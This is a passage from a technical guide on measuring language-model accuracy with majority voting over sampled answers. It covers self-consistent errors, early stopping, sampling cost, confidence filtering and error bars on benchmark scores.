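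In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied mistakes that every sample repeats. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 sampled answers meant the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer errors of other kinds. As a model improves, checking whether its samples agree may therefore miss a growing share of its errors.

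Tan and colleagues also tested ways of detecting errors. They scored each method by its *AUROC*, the probability that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a method based on how much the samples agreed in meaning scored 0.88 on ordinary errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The 0.46 follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors, since they had selected errors on which the samples agreed completely.

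The results for other methods are more informative, because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't guarantee that they fail. When the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true, the AUROC was 0.76 on ordinary errors but 0.63 on self-consistent ones. The AUROC for a probe of the model's internal state was 0.92 on ordinary errors and 0.79 on self-consistent ones. Adding a probe of a second model that had read the same answer raised the 0.79 to 0.87, so a different model can supply some of the information that the first probe misses.

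### Votes that lower accuracy on most questions

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Utkarsh Bahuguna measured how often voting lowers accuracy on individual questions, using the 198 in GPQA Diamond. Bahuguna drew 64 rationales per question from two small models at a temperature of 0.7, then compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a 64-sample vote for each question.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
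|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a vote among 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Total accuracy rose even though voting lowered accuracy on most questions, because the gains were larger than the losses. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, the right answer has a probability below 50%, so voting can lower accuracy by at most 50 points. On a four-option question, the right answer can be the most likely one with just over 25%, so voting can raise accuracy by nearly 75 points. A question that a model gets right 5% of the time loses only 5 points, but it still counts as harmed.

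The share of harmed questions is also close to what the models' low accuracy implies. With 64 samples, a question counts as harmed whenever a wrong answer wins the vote and the right answer appears at least once. Qwen's vote was wrong on 63% of the questions, and the right answer appeared on most of those, which gives the harmed share of 56.6%. Voting still suits a user who wants as many right answers as possible, but the harm matters more to someone who needs to know which answers to trust.

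Bahuguna had fixed the main predictions in advance, after looking at 47 of the questions, and the results on the other 151 confirmed them. One was that simple rules would fail to identify which questions to vote on. The agreement rule drew eight samples. If at least six agreed, it returned their answer, and otherwise it took the full vote of 64. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost the same as always taking the full vote, and used an average of 40 and 46 samples per question, respectively.

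This rule had little chance of raising accuracy, because it returns the most common answer either way. If six of the first eight samples share a mistake, the rule returns that mistake, and the full vote would nearly always do the same. A rule that used the answer key to pick the best number of samples for each question would score 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. Those figures are a few points too high, because they come from using the same samples to choose the number and to measure the result.

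A better test of agreement is how often the winning answer was right at each level.

| Agreement | Qwen2.5 7B: questions | Qwen2.5 7B: vote right | Llama 3 8B: questions | Llama 3 8B: vote right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

Qwen's answers were right more often when agreement was high, but even then only about half were right. For Llama, agreement was not a useful sign of whether an answer was right. Its highest agreement level covers only 35 questions, and the vote was right on ten of them, so the small drop in accuracy from the lower levels could easily be chance.

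Another rule used *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If the average entropy over each reply was low, the rule returned the most common of four answers, and otherwise the most common of 64. This did not help either. The replies averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so the average entropy mostly measured how predictable the prose was. Like the agreement rule, it also returned the most common answer whether it used four answers or 64.

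The study covers one hard benchmark and two small models that do not reason by default. Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% that guessing would give, so Qwen's results are better evidence. Bahuguna tried to include three reasoning models, but one was unavailable and the other two often ran out of tokens before answering. Raising the token limit would have cost too much.

### Whether reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

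*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off. Using the same model avoided the differences in training that usually exist between a reasoning model and an ordinary one. The 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions answered each of 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times in each mode, at a temperature of 0.6.

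The main measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If n of the samples on a question are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer a, this chance is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

On question 4 of the invented benchmark in the first section, all four wrong replies were 16, so C is 1. On question 3, the three wrong replies all differed, so C is 0. On question 5, the wrong replies were 60, 60, 45, 60 and 80, so C is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4), or 0.3. Unlike agreement, C excludes the right answers, so it measures how concentrated the errors are. Calculating C requires an answer key and at least two wrong replies.

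The table gives the average C for each benchmark and the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right.

| Benchmark and model size | C, reasoning off | C, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500, 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME, 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
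| AIME, 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC, 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC, 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

Wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on than off in all ten comparisons. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the probability of ten increases would be $2^{-10}$, or about 0.1%. The comparisons are not fully independent, because they come from two models and reuse the same questions, and only six of the ten differences are statistically significant on their own. A preference for certain option letters cannot fully explain the increase, because it also appears on the open-ended mathematics benchmarks (MATH-500,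 AIME and AMC).

The models made fewer errors with reasoning on, so the questions they still got wrong may have been ones where a particular mistake was especially likely. To check this, Althoubi kept only questions on which the same model had at least two wrong samples with reasoning on and at least two with it off. C still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, and the typical rise was almost the same as before this restriction.

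More concentrated errors should make voting less effective, but reasoning also left fewer questions where that concentration could matter. When most samples were right, the vote was almost always right too. The share of questions on which most samples were wrong fell in every comparison, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. Some of these questions had no right samples, so the vote could have gone either way on even fewer.

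On questions where one to three of the eight samples were right, the vote was right 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for other models. The difference is in the expected direction, but there were too few such questions to be sure of it.

#### The gain as a share of headroom

To compare how much voting helps models of different accuracy, Althoubi divided the gain by the headroom:

$$\text{share of headroom gained} = \frac{\text{majority-vote} - \text{single-sample}}{1 - \text{single-sample}}$$

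In the invented benchmark, voting raised accuracy from 44% to 60%, which is 29% of the possible 56-point gain. On MATH-500, voting among eight samples achieved nearly the same share of the possible gain for both kinds of model, averaging 25.0% for four reasoning models and 24.9% for four non-reasoning models. In points, the average gain was 1.1 for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, but the reasoning models had at most 5.2 points left to gain, while the others had 9.8 to 15.6.

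The near-perfect match is partly luck, since the individual models range from 0.17 to 0.32. Althoubi's baseline is one reply per question. If the baseline is instead the average accuracy of all eight replies, the same data give about 0.21 and 0.23, which supports the same conclusion. On the other four benchmarks combined, the reasoning models gained a larger share, 0.163 against 0.091.

The ratio becomes unreliable when a model has little headroom left. A model with 4.2 points of headroom on 500 questions can answer at most 21 more correctly, so a single question changes its share of headroom by almost 5 points. A published share should therefore include the two accuracies and the number of questions.

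### Giving confident samples more weight

Wang and colleagues found no gain on GSM8K from weighting replies by their probability. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods, using signals such as token probabilities, reply length and the number of hedging words, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 resulting weighted votes was significantly better than a plain vote after a correction for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five passed the usual significance threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

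The weighted and plain votes gave the same result in 98.5% of cases, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. These tests rule out a large benefit from weighting but could easily miss a small one.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, did find a small gain. They tested nine models on about 17,000 questions, many more than Althoubi's 1,171. In their best method, they asked the model whether each of its replies was correct and weighted the reply by the probability of "yes". With ten samples, this raised accuracy over a plain vote by an average of 1.1% in relative terms, which would take a score of 70% to about 70.8%.

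Taubenfeld and colleagues explain why a confidence signal can be well calibrated, meaning that its values match the actual rates of success, and still not help a vote. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones. A signal that assigns 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one is perfectly calibrated. But it gives every sample on a question the same weight, so it can't change the vote. In their tests, the best-calibrated method was the least useful for weighting.

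Bahuguna found that, across all questions, Qwen2.5 7B assigned a very high probability to its chosen option letter in 82.0% of right samples and 76.2% of wrong ones. Among samples for the same question, it was not detectably more certain of right answers than wrong ones. Even when a sample disagreed with the majority, the model typically gave its chosen letter odds of more than 700 million to one over the next option. The model seems to have settled on an answer while writing the rationale, so its certainty about the final letter is weak evidence that the rationale was sound.

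### How agreement can be informative and still mislead

The positive correlations are compatible with the high error rates. A correlation measures whether accuracy tends to be higher on questions with more agreement, but a user who accepts high-agreement answers needs to know what share of them are wrong. That share depends heavily on the model's overall accuracy.

Suppose agreement is high on 90% of the questions that a vote gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. On 1,000 questions with 90% accuracy, there are 810 right answers with high agreement and 60 wrong ones, so 7% of the high-agreement answers are wrong. With 40% accuracy, there are 360 of each, so half of the high-agreement answers are wrong. But the correlation between high agreement and correctness is slightly higher in the second case, 0.33 against 0.27. Users therefore can't judge how far to trust high agreement on one benchmark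 from a correlation measured on another.

Most errors can have high agreement even when most high-agreement answers are right. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested models from two leading families on financial questions, changing the wording of each question instead of resampling the rationale. For 60% of the errors, the model gave the same answer to at least 80% of the variants, and in 77.7% of those cases it gave the same wrong answer to every variant. According to Bahuguna, these models answered about nine in ten questions correctly. The consistent errors would then be about 6% of all answers, but a user who checked only the inconsistent answers would miss most of the mistakes.

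Wrong samples can agree more easily on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones. Two wrong calculations on an open-ended problem can end in any of thousands of numbers, while each GPQA question has only three wrong options, all written to be plausible. Althoubi's values of C are much higher on the multiple-choice benchmarks than on AIME. Guessing also makes agreement less informative on multiple-choice questions, because a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one.

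Althoubi turns this into an upper limit on the AUROC. Let a be the model's accuracy and c the accuracy of random guessing, and assume that the model either knows the answer or guesses. It then knows the answer to a share $K = (a-c)/(1-c)$ of the questions, and the limit is

$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{(1-K)\,c}{2a}$$

Google's Gemma 3 12B had an accuracy of 38.6% on the GPQA replies that gave a valid option, so K is 0.18 and the limit is about 0.74. Its agreement had an AUROC of 0.61, which is weak, but less so when compared with that limit than with a perfect 1. Agreement did much better for Qwen3 8B on MATH-500, where its AUROC was 0.95 with reasoning off and 0.92 with reasoning on.

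Agreement among samples is therefore a reasonable way to decide which answers to check first, and it can help decide when to stop sampling early. It can be treated as a probability of being correct only after someone has compared it with an answer key for the same model and kind of question.

### Checks an evaluator can run

**Accuracy by agreement level.** The evaluator groups the questions by agreement, as in Bahuguna's table, and gives the number of questions and the accuracy of the vote in each group. The share of all errors that fall in the highest group is also useful, since a reviewer who trusts high agreement would miss those errors. Agreement levels are not comparable across question formats. GPQA questions have four options, so agreement can't fall below 25%, and 50% agreement means less there than on AIME. If only part of the data has an answer key, that part should include high-agreement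 questions as well as disputed ones.

The evaluator should then read the replies to questions where nearly every sample contradicts the answer key. Some of these disagreements are real errors by the model, but others come from failures to extract the answer or mistakes in the key itself. Hoshino and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in more than 9% of MMLU's questions.

High agreement on a multiple-choice letter may partly reflect a preference for that position. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions by drawing 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 with each of two random orders. The vote's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. With so few questions, the margins of error overlap. The correct answers were also spread evenly over the four letters in the original order, so shuffling should not lower average accuracy if a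 model simply prefers some letters.

The instability of the answers is clearer evidence. The smaller model's most common answer was the same option text in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and the larger model's on 56%. Both models also chose D only about 15% of the time, whichever option was listed there. An evaluator can run this check by repeating the vote with the options in several random orders, translating each letter back into its option's text, and counting how often the same text wins. The evaluator can also give every sample its own random order, which stops a preference for one letter from concentrating votes on one answer. The published description should mention per-sample ordering, because the samples no longer share the same prompt.

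A second model can expose an error that the first one repeats only if it doesn't make the same error. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Ding found more overlap on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as often as expected from their general preferences.

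*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges, compared with 0.39 for the nine judges in the previous section. A standard formula, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, converts n judges with an average correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges, which is about 3.5 for these ten. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests, though disagreement is still a useful warning. The researchers recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes the models share.

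**Gains and losses per question.** For each question, the evaluator subtracts the share of correct samples from the vote's score. In the invented benchmark, the vote gains 40 points on question 2 and 60 on question 3, loses 20 on question 4, and changes nothing on the other two, for an average gain of 16 points. A published score should come with the number of questions that gained and lost and the size of the changes, because in a count alone, a drop from 1% to zero looks the same as a drop from 45% to zero. The questions with the largest losses are the most useful to read, because many of their samples were correct but were outvoted by a more common wrong answer.

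## Choosing the number of samples and weighing the cost

Each additional sample takes about as much compute as the one before it but usually adds less accuracy. To choose how many samples to draw, an evaluator needs to know how accuracy changes with the number of samples in the vote and how many tokens each sample uses.

### Drawing accuracy against the number of samples

One pool of n saved replies per question is enough to draw the whole curve. For each smaller number k, the evaluator averages over every set of k replies, as in the first section:

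$$\text{majority-vote}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}} \sum_{|S|=k} h_i(S)$$

Here S is a set of k replies, and $h_i(S)$ is the credit that a vote among them earns on question i, with ties handled as before. The invented five-question benchmark gives this curve.

| Replies in the vote | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
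| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 44% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 44% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 46% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |

Accuracy is still rising at five replies, so this pool is too small to show where the curve levels off. The last point is also the noisiest, because a pool of five contains only one set of five. A pool about twice as large as the largest vote being considered avoids this problem.

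Gui and colleagues prove that if the replies are independent, the average over subsets is an unbiased estimate of the accuracy of a fresh vote of k. A pool of 64 has more than a quadrillion subsets of 17, so their algorithm counts subsets without listing them. It fixes the number of right answers in the subset, goes through the wrong answers one at a time, and counts the ways to fill the remaining places without any wrong answer getting more votes than the right one. Averaging over 2,000 random subsets is simpler to program, and its typical error in their tests was 0.2 to 0.6 points.

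Inconsistent matches between answers can also affect the curve. For mathematical answers with this problem, *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) describes regrouping the answers within each subset. The extraction rule should stay the same along the whole curve. When Gui's group read only the last boxed expression in one model's replies to MATH-500, 36.5% of the replies had no usable answer, and the accuracy of a nine-reply vote fell from 54.9% to 37.4%.

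Comparing votes that roughly double in size helps show where a curve levels off. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with Qwen2.5 7B on 80 questions from each of two benchmarks.

| Replies in the vote | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.2% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| MATH | 48.8% | 48.8% | 62.5% | 70.0% | 73.8% |

Going from 8 to 16 replies per question did not improve accuracy on GSM8K. On MATH it added 3.8 points, so accuracy may still rise beyond 16 replies, but that gain is only three of the 80 questions.

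On hard benchmarks, voting over many more replies can keep improving accuracy. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, collected at least 80 replies per question from 11 open-weight models and estimated the accuracy that each model's vote approaches as replies are added. This limit exceeded single-reply accuracy by 0.3 to 23 points in all 35 combinations of model and benchmark that they list. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy was still rising between 10 and 100 replies on all four benchmarks. Its accuracy rose from 74.4% with a single reply to an estimated limit of 90.0% on AIME 2025, but only from 92.8% to 96.0% on MATH-500. The researchers removed replies with no readable answer, which favors models that often fail to give one.

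### What the samples cost

For N questions with n replies each, the cost is

$$\text{cost} = N \times n \times (L_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + L_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

where $L_{\text{in}}$ and $L_{\text{out}}$ are the average numbers of tokens in the prompt and the reply, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token. Hidden reasoning tokens count as part of the reply. The prompt matters most when it contains long documents or many worked examples, because the evaluator may pay for it n times.

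The length of the rationale can affect the cost more than the number of samples does. The two small models that Bahuguna tested on GPQA Diamond wrote about 600 tokens per reply. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled GPT-OSS-120B 512 times on each of the 30 questions in AIME 2025, which generated 323 million tokens, or about 21,000 per reply. The table applies these two lengths to a benchmark of 500 questions. It excludes prompt tokens and assumes an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens.

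| Replies per question | Short rationale (600 tokens) | Long rationale (21,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 | $105 |
| 8 | $24 | $840 |
| 16 | $48 | $1,680 |
| 64 | $192 | $6,720 |

The costs are proportional to the price per token, so at $2 per million tokens each would be a fifth as large. One long rationale costs as much as 35 short ones.

Dividing the number of extra replies by the number of extra right answers shows whether a larger vote is worthwhile. Gui and colleagues found that going from 9 to 17 votes per question raised accuracy by 0.19 to 0.56 percentage points on 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate subjects. That is 7 to 20 more right answers for 28,800 more replies, or at least 1,400 replies for each additional right answer. Few users would generate that many, although an evaluator might if two models were very close in accuracy.

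### Small gains near the ceiling

*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) argues that voting has become wasteful for strong models. Loo tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with up to 20 rationales per question on MATH-500 and HotpotQA, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro with up to 15 on MATH-500. On HotpotQA, sampling 20 rationales raised Flash-Lite's accuracy by 0.4 points, or one question out of the 250 tested, and used about 20 times as many tokens.

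Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 98% with one rationale to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Using 15 rationales instead of one added 1.6 points for about 15 times the tokens. Three rationales achieved three quarters of that gain with roughly a fifth of the tokens, so 15 is much harder to justify than three. Going from one to 15 cut the error rate by 80%, but that is only four questions out of 250 or eight out of 500 (Loo does not give the number used for this model).

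Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at around ten rationales and fell slightly after 15. Loo suggests that occasional wrong rationales caused errors in the aggregation step. The drop is weak evidence about majority voting, because Loo had a second model read the rationales and choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes as Wang and colleagues did. That model may have chosen less accurately from 20 rationales than from ten. When a program counts the answers, a few wrong rationales can't outvote a large majority. Chance could also explain a small drop on 250 questions.

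Loo's results support using few samples when a single reply is nearly always right. They don't show that voting has stopped helping strong models on harder questions, where Komiyama's group found much larger gains.

### Stopping early when the answers agree

A fixed number of samples spends as much on easy questions as on hard ones. *Adaptive stopping* instead ends the sampling on a question once one answer has a clear lead. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, do this as follows:

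1. Draw one reply and add its answer to the count.
2. Find the vote counts of the two most common answers, $v_1$ and $v_2$.
3. Estimate the probability that the leading answer is really more likely than the runner-up.
4. If this probability is above 0.95, stop and return the leader. Otherwise, draw another reply, up to a maximum of 40.

For step 3, let θ be the leader's share of the probability that the model gives to these two answers together. If every value of θ is equally plausible at the start, then after the votes θ has a Beta distribution, and the rule needs

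$$P\left(\theta > \tfrac{1}{2}\right), \quad \theta \sim \text{Beta}(v_1+1,\ v_2+1)$$

This equals the chance of at most $v_1$ heads in $v_1+v_2+1$ flips of a fair coin. For three votes to none it is 15/16, or 0.94, which is just too low. For four to none it is 31/32, or 0.97, so sampling stops. The leader needs six votes if the runner-up has one, and eight if the runner-up has two.

For GPT-3.5, the rule reduced the average number of samples from 40 to 10, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.2%. Vicuna 13B was less accurate, and its answers agreed with each other less. It needed 21.7 samples on average and scored about the same as with 40.

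Later versions change the stopping test. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) lists rules based on the stability of recent answers, the estimated difficulty of the question, or both the reasoning and the answers. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates written rationales with programs and also stops if the two kinds of solution agree. Li and Long draw a small first batch of replies and use it to decide how many more to draw. Komiyama and colleagues use a rule that allows for answers that have not appeared yet. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, it used three samples on average to match a fixed vote of ten, and about ten to match a fixed vote of 100. It saved a smaller share of tokens than of samples, because the questions on which it stopped early tended to have shorter replies.

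#### Why early stopping can change the score

The answer that leads after four replies may not win after 40. If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 and one wrong answer has 0.4, the first four replies all give the wrong answer in 2.6% of runs, and sampling stops. Had those runs continued to 40 replies, the right answer would have won the vote in about 71% of them. The rule also tests the lead after every reply, so a lead that arises by chance has several opportunities to cross the threshold, and "95%" overstates how reliable the stopping decision is.

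Liu and colleagues compared several stopping rules with a full vote of 16 replies, using the same saved replies for each. On GSM8K, every rule that answered all the questions scored 88.8%, the same as the full vote. On MATH, where the full vote scored 73.8%, the most aggressive rule scored 70.0% with an average of 3.7 replies, and two others scored 72.5% with about four. A more cautious rule matched the full vote with six. These differences are only one to three questions, but they show that the stopping rule can change a score even when the model's replies stay the same.

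Stopping early can also raise measured accuracy when the model's most probable answer is wrong, but this doesn't mean the model has improved.

According to *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), a rule that limits the chance of stopping on the wrong leader to 5% can't stop before the 53rd sample, even if every sample agrees. An option that needs fewer samples, which *EMS* (2026) uses for votes among several agents, is to stop only when the remaining votes can't change the winner. In a vote of 40, this takes at least 21 replies, so it saves less than half of them, but it always returns the same answer as the full vote.

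Some rules can also leave questions unanswered. The rule that Liu's group proposes gave answers to half of the MATH questions, and 82.5% of those answers were right. Counting each unanswered question as an error lowers its score to 41.2%. The full vote would have been right on 26 of the 40 unanswered questions. An accuracy figure that excludes unanswered questions is therefore not comparable with an ordinary benchmark score.

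Early stopping also makes the saved replies less useful for other measurements. If sampling stops at four votes to none, the recorded agreement is 100%, whatever the next 36 replies would have been. The share of correct replies is also a biased estimate of single-sample accuracy, because the answers determine when sampling stops. For a benchmark, a fixed number of replies is usually worth the extra computation. Early stopping suits products where only the answer matters better.

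### Other uses of the same compute

One long rationale can use as many tokens as 35 short ones, and the better choice depends on the model and the task. An evaluator can compare them by plotting accuracy against total tokens instead of the number of replies, with a separate curve for each reasoning setting. If one long rationale scores higher than a vote among 35 short ones, the longer setting is the better use of the tokens.

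Cutting long rationales short to allow more votes is risky, as the steep losses under Ariel's lower token limit showed. Stopping a rationale once its answer looks settled is also risky. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) describes tests in which a model was repeatedly prompted for its current answer while it was still reasoning. Three answers in a row agreed at some point in 679 of 684 rationales, half the time within the first tenth of the text. Those early answers were less accurate than the ones the model gave after it finished reasoning.

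**Confidence filtering.** Fu and colleagues' method, DeepConf, discards low-confidence replies. It scores each token by how concentrated the model's probabilities were on one option, then averages these scores over a stretch of text. One version averages over the last 2,048 tokens of each reply, keeps the 10% of replies with the highest confidence, and weights their votes by confidence. The table compares it with a plain vote on AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, two sets of 30 competition problems.

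| Model and benchmark | One reply | Vote among 512 | Most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Filtering helped DeepSeek-8B a great deal, made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B, and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on HMMT. The researchers attribute such losses to the model being overconfident in wrong answers. Keeping 90% of the replies was safer but usually changed little. The scores are averages over 64 repeated draws, so they have little sampling noise, but each benchmark has only 30 questions.

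Another version of DeepConf saves tokens by stopping a reply as soon as its confidence drops too low. It first generates 16 complete replies to set the threshold, and it stops sampling a question once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME, it used 84.7% fewer tokens than the plain vote and reached 97.9% accuracy, compared with 97.1%. But the plain vote always used 512 replies, while DeepConf could also stop when the answers agreed. Part of the saving therefore comes from adaptive stopping, which doesn't need confidence scores.

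The benefit may also depend on a very large pool of replies. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that similar filters barely changed the vote among 128 replies, except when they kept only 10%. As the previous section described, Althoubi found no weighted vote significantly better than a plain one. Confidence filtering also needs token probabilities. An evaluator should choose the filter before seeing the scores.

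The extra compute can also be used to check the majority answer. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took votes among 16 replies from three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. They then generated eight more solutions to each problem and replaced the majority answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one, with the minimum set at five, six, seven or eight.

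When the eight solutions were ordinary rationales from the same model, they almost never overturned the vote, as expected from the vote's convergence. Accuracy rose by 0.74 points when five had to agree and by 0.15 points when six did, and it did not change when seven or eight had to agree.

Programs worked better. The model wrote eight programs to solve the problem, and ordinary software ran them. When five had to agree, they corrected 2.81 errors per 100 cases and introduced 0.67. When six had to agree, they corrected 2.59 and introduced none. The net gains are similar, at 2.15 and 2.59 points, but a user who wants to avoid losing right answers would prefer the stricter rule. A score obtained with programs also measures the model together with a code interpreter, not the model alone.

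Letting a more accurate model's solutions override a weaker model's vote corrected 9.04 errors per 100 cases when five solutions had to agree, but using the more accurate model alone was simpler and at least as good. The weakest model's vote was right 69.6% of the time. Overrides from the strongest model, Qwen3-30B, raised this to 83.6% using 24 replies in total, while a vote among Qwen3-30B's eight replies alone scored 84.0%.

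Across the study's three models, the right answer appeared among the 16 original replies in only 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong, so a better way of choosing among those replies could correct at most that share of the errors.

### A rule for choosing the number

An evaluator who wants to reproduce a published majority-vote score should use the published number of samples, even if accuracy levels off sooner. If the aim is a single-sample score, the number of samples affects only the precision of the estimate, not the accuracy being estimated. For a new majority-vote score, the following procedure works:

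1. Draw about 32 replies to each of 100 pilot questions that resemble the benchmark but are not part of it.
2. Plot the average accuracy of votes among 1, 3, 5, 9 and 17 replies.
3. Choose the smallest vote for which the next step up would add less than one point, or less than its cost justifies. On 100 questions, one point is a single question, so a finer threshold would mostly respond to noise.
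4. Use that number for every question and every model in the comparison, and publish it with the average number of tokens per reply.

If accuracy is still rising at 17 replies, the evaluator can sample more replies or report the score as the result of a 17-reply vote, without implying that the model can't score higher.

Without a pilot, it is reasonable to sample three replies per question when a single reply is right at least 95% of the time, and nine when it is right less often. For open-ended competition mathematics, 33 or more can be worthwhile, because the accuracy of the vote has kept improving well beyond ten replies.

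## Putting error bars on the score

Many of the scores compared in the previous sections differed by only a few test questions, and an evaluator needs to know when chance could explain such a difference. Evaluators usually measure this uncertainty with the *standard error*, the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited data would give. A range of about two standard errors on either side of the measured score is a 95% confidence interval. About 95% of intervals calculated this way will contain the true score.

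### Which questions and which replies

A score would change if the evaluator drew new replies to the same questions, and it would also change with a different set of equally suitable questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population and gives a formula that covers both sources of uncertainty. Let $x_i$ be the chance that one reply to question i is right. If the evaluator averages K replies to each of Q questions, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is

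$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{Q}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\text{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right)$$

Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model. E[x(1−x)] is the average variance of a single reply, and only this term shrinks as K grows.

In this example, a model answers 198 two-answer questions, the same number as in GPQA Diamond. Its chance x of answering correctly is 0.9 on half of them and 0.1 on the other half, so its expected accuracy is 50%, Var(x) is 0.16 and E[x(1−x)] is 0.09. The table gives the standard error when each question's score is the average over its replies, and when it is decided by a majority vote among the same number of replies.

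| Replies per question | Average of the replies | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 2.9 points | 3.6 points |
| Unlimited | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |

Even unlimited replies per question would reduce the standard error of the average score by less than a point, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. They wouldn't reduce the standard error of the vote's score at all. With enough replies, the vote is right on every question where a single reply has a 0.9 chance of being correct, and wrong on every question where that chance is 0.1. Each question then scores 1 or 0, so the variance between questions rises from 0.16 to 0.25, which exactly cancels the reduction in noise from the replies.

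Rerunning a large vote on the same questions would therefore give almost the same score, although the standard error is still 3.6 points. The spread between reruns is a suitable error bar only for accuracy on those particular questions. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that the US standards agency NIST calls accuracy on a fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy*, and accuracy on the broader population of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. In the example, the standard error of benchmark accuracy is 2.1 points with one reply per question and 0.7 when ten replies per question are averaged.

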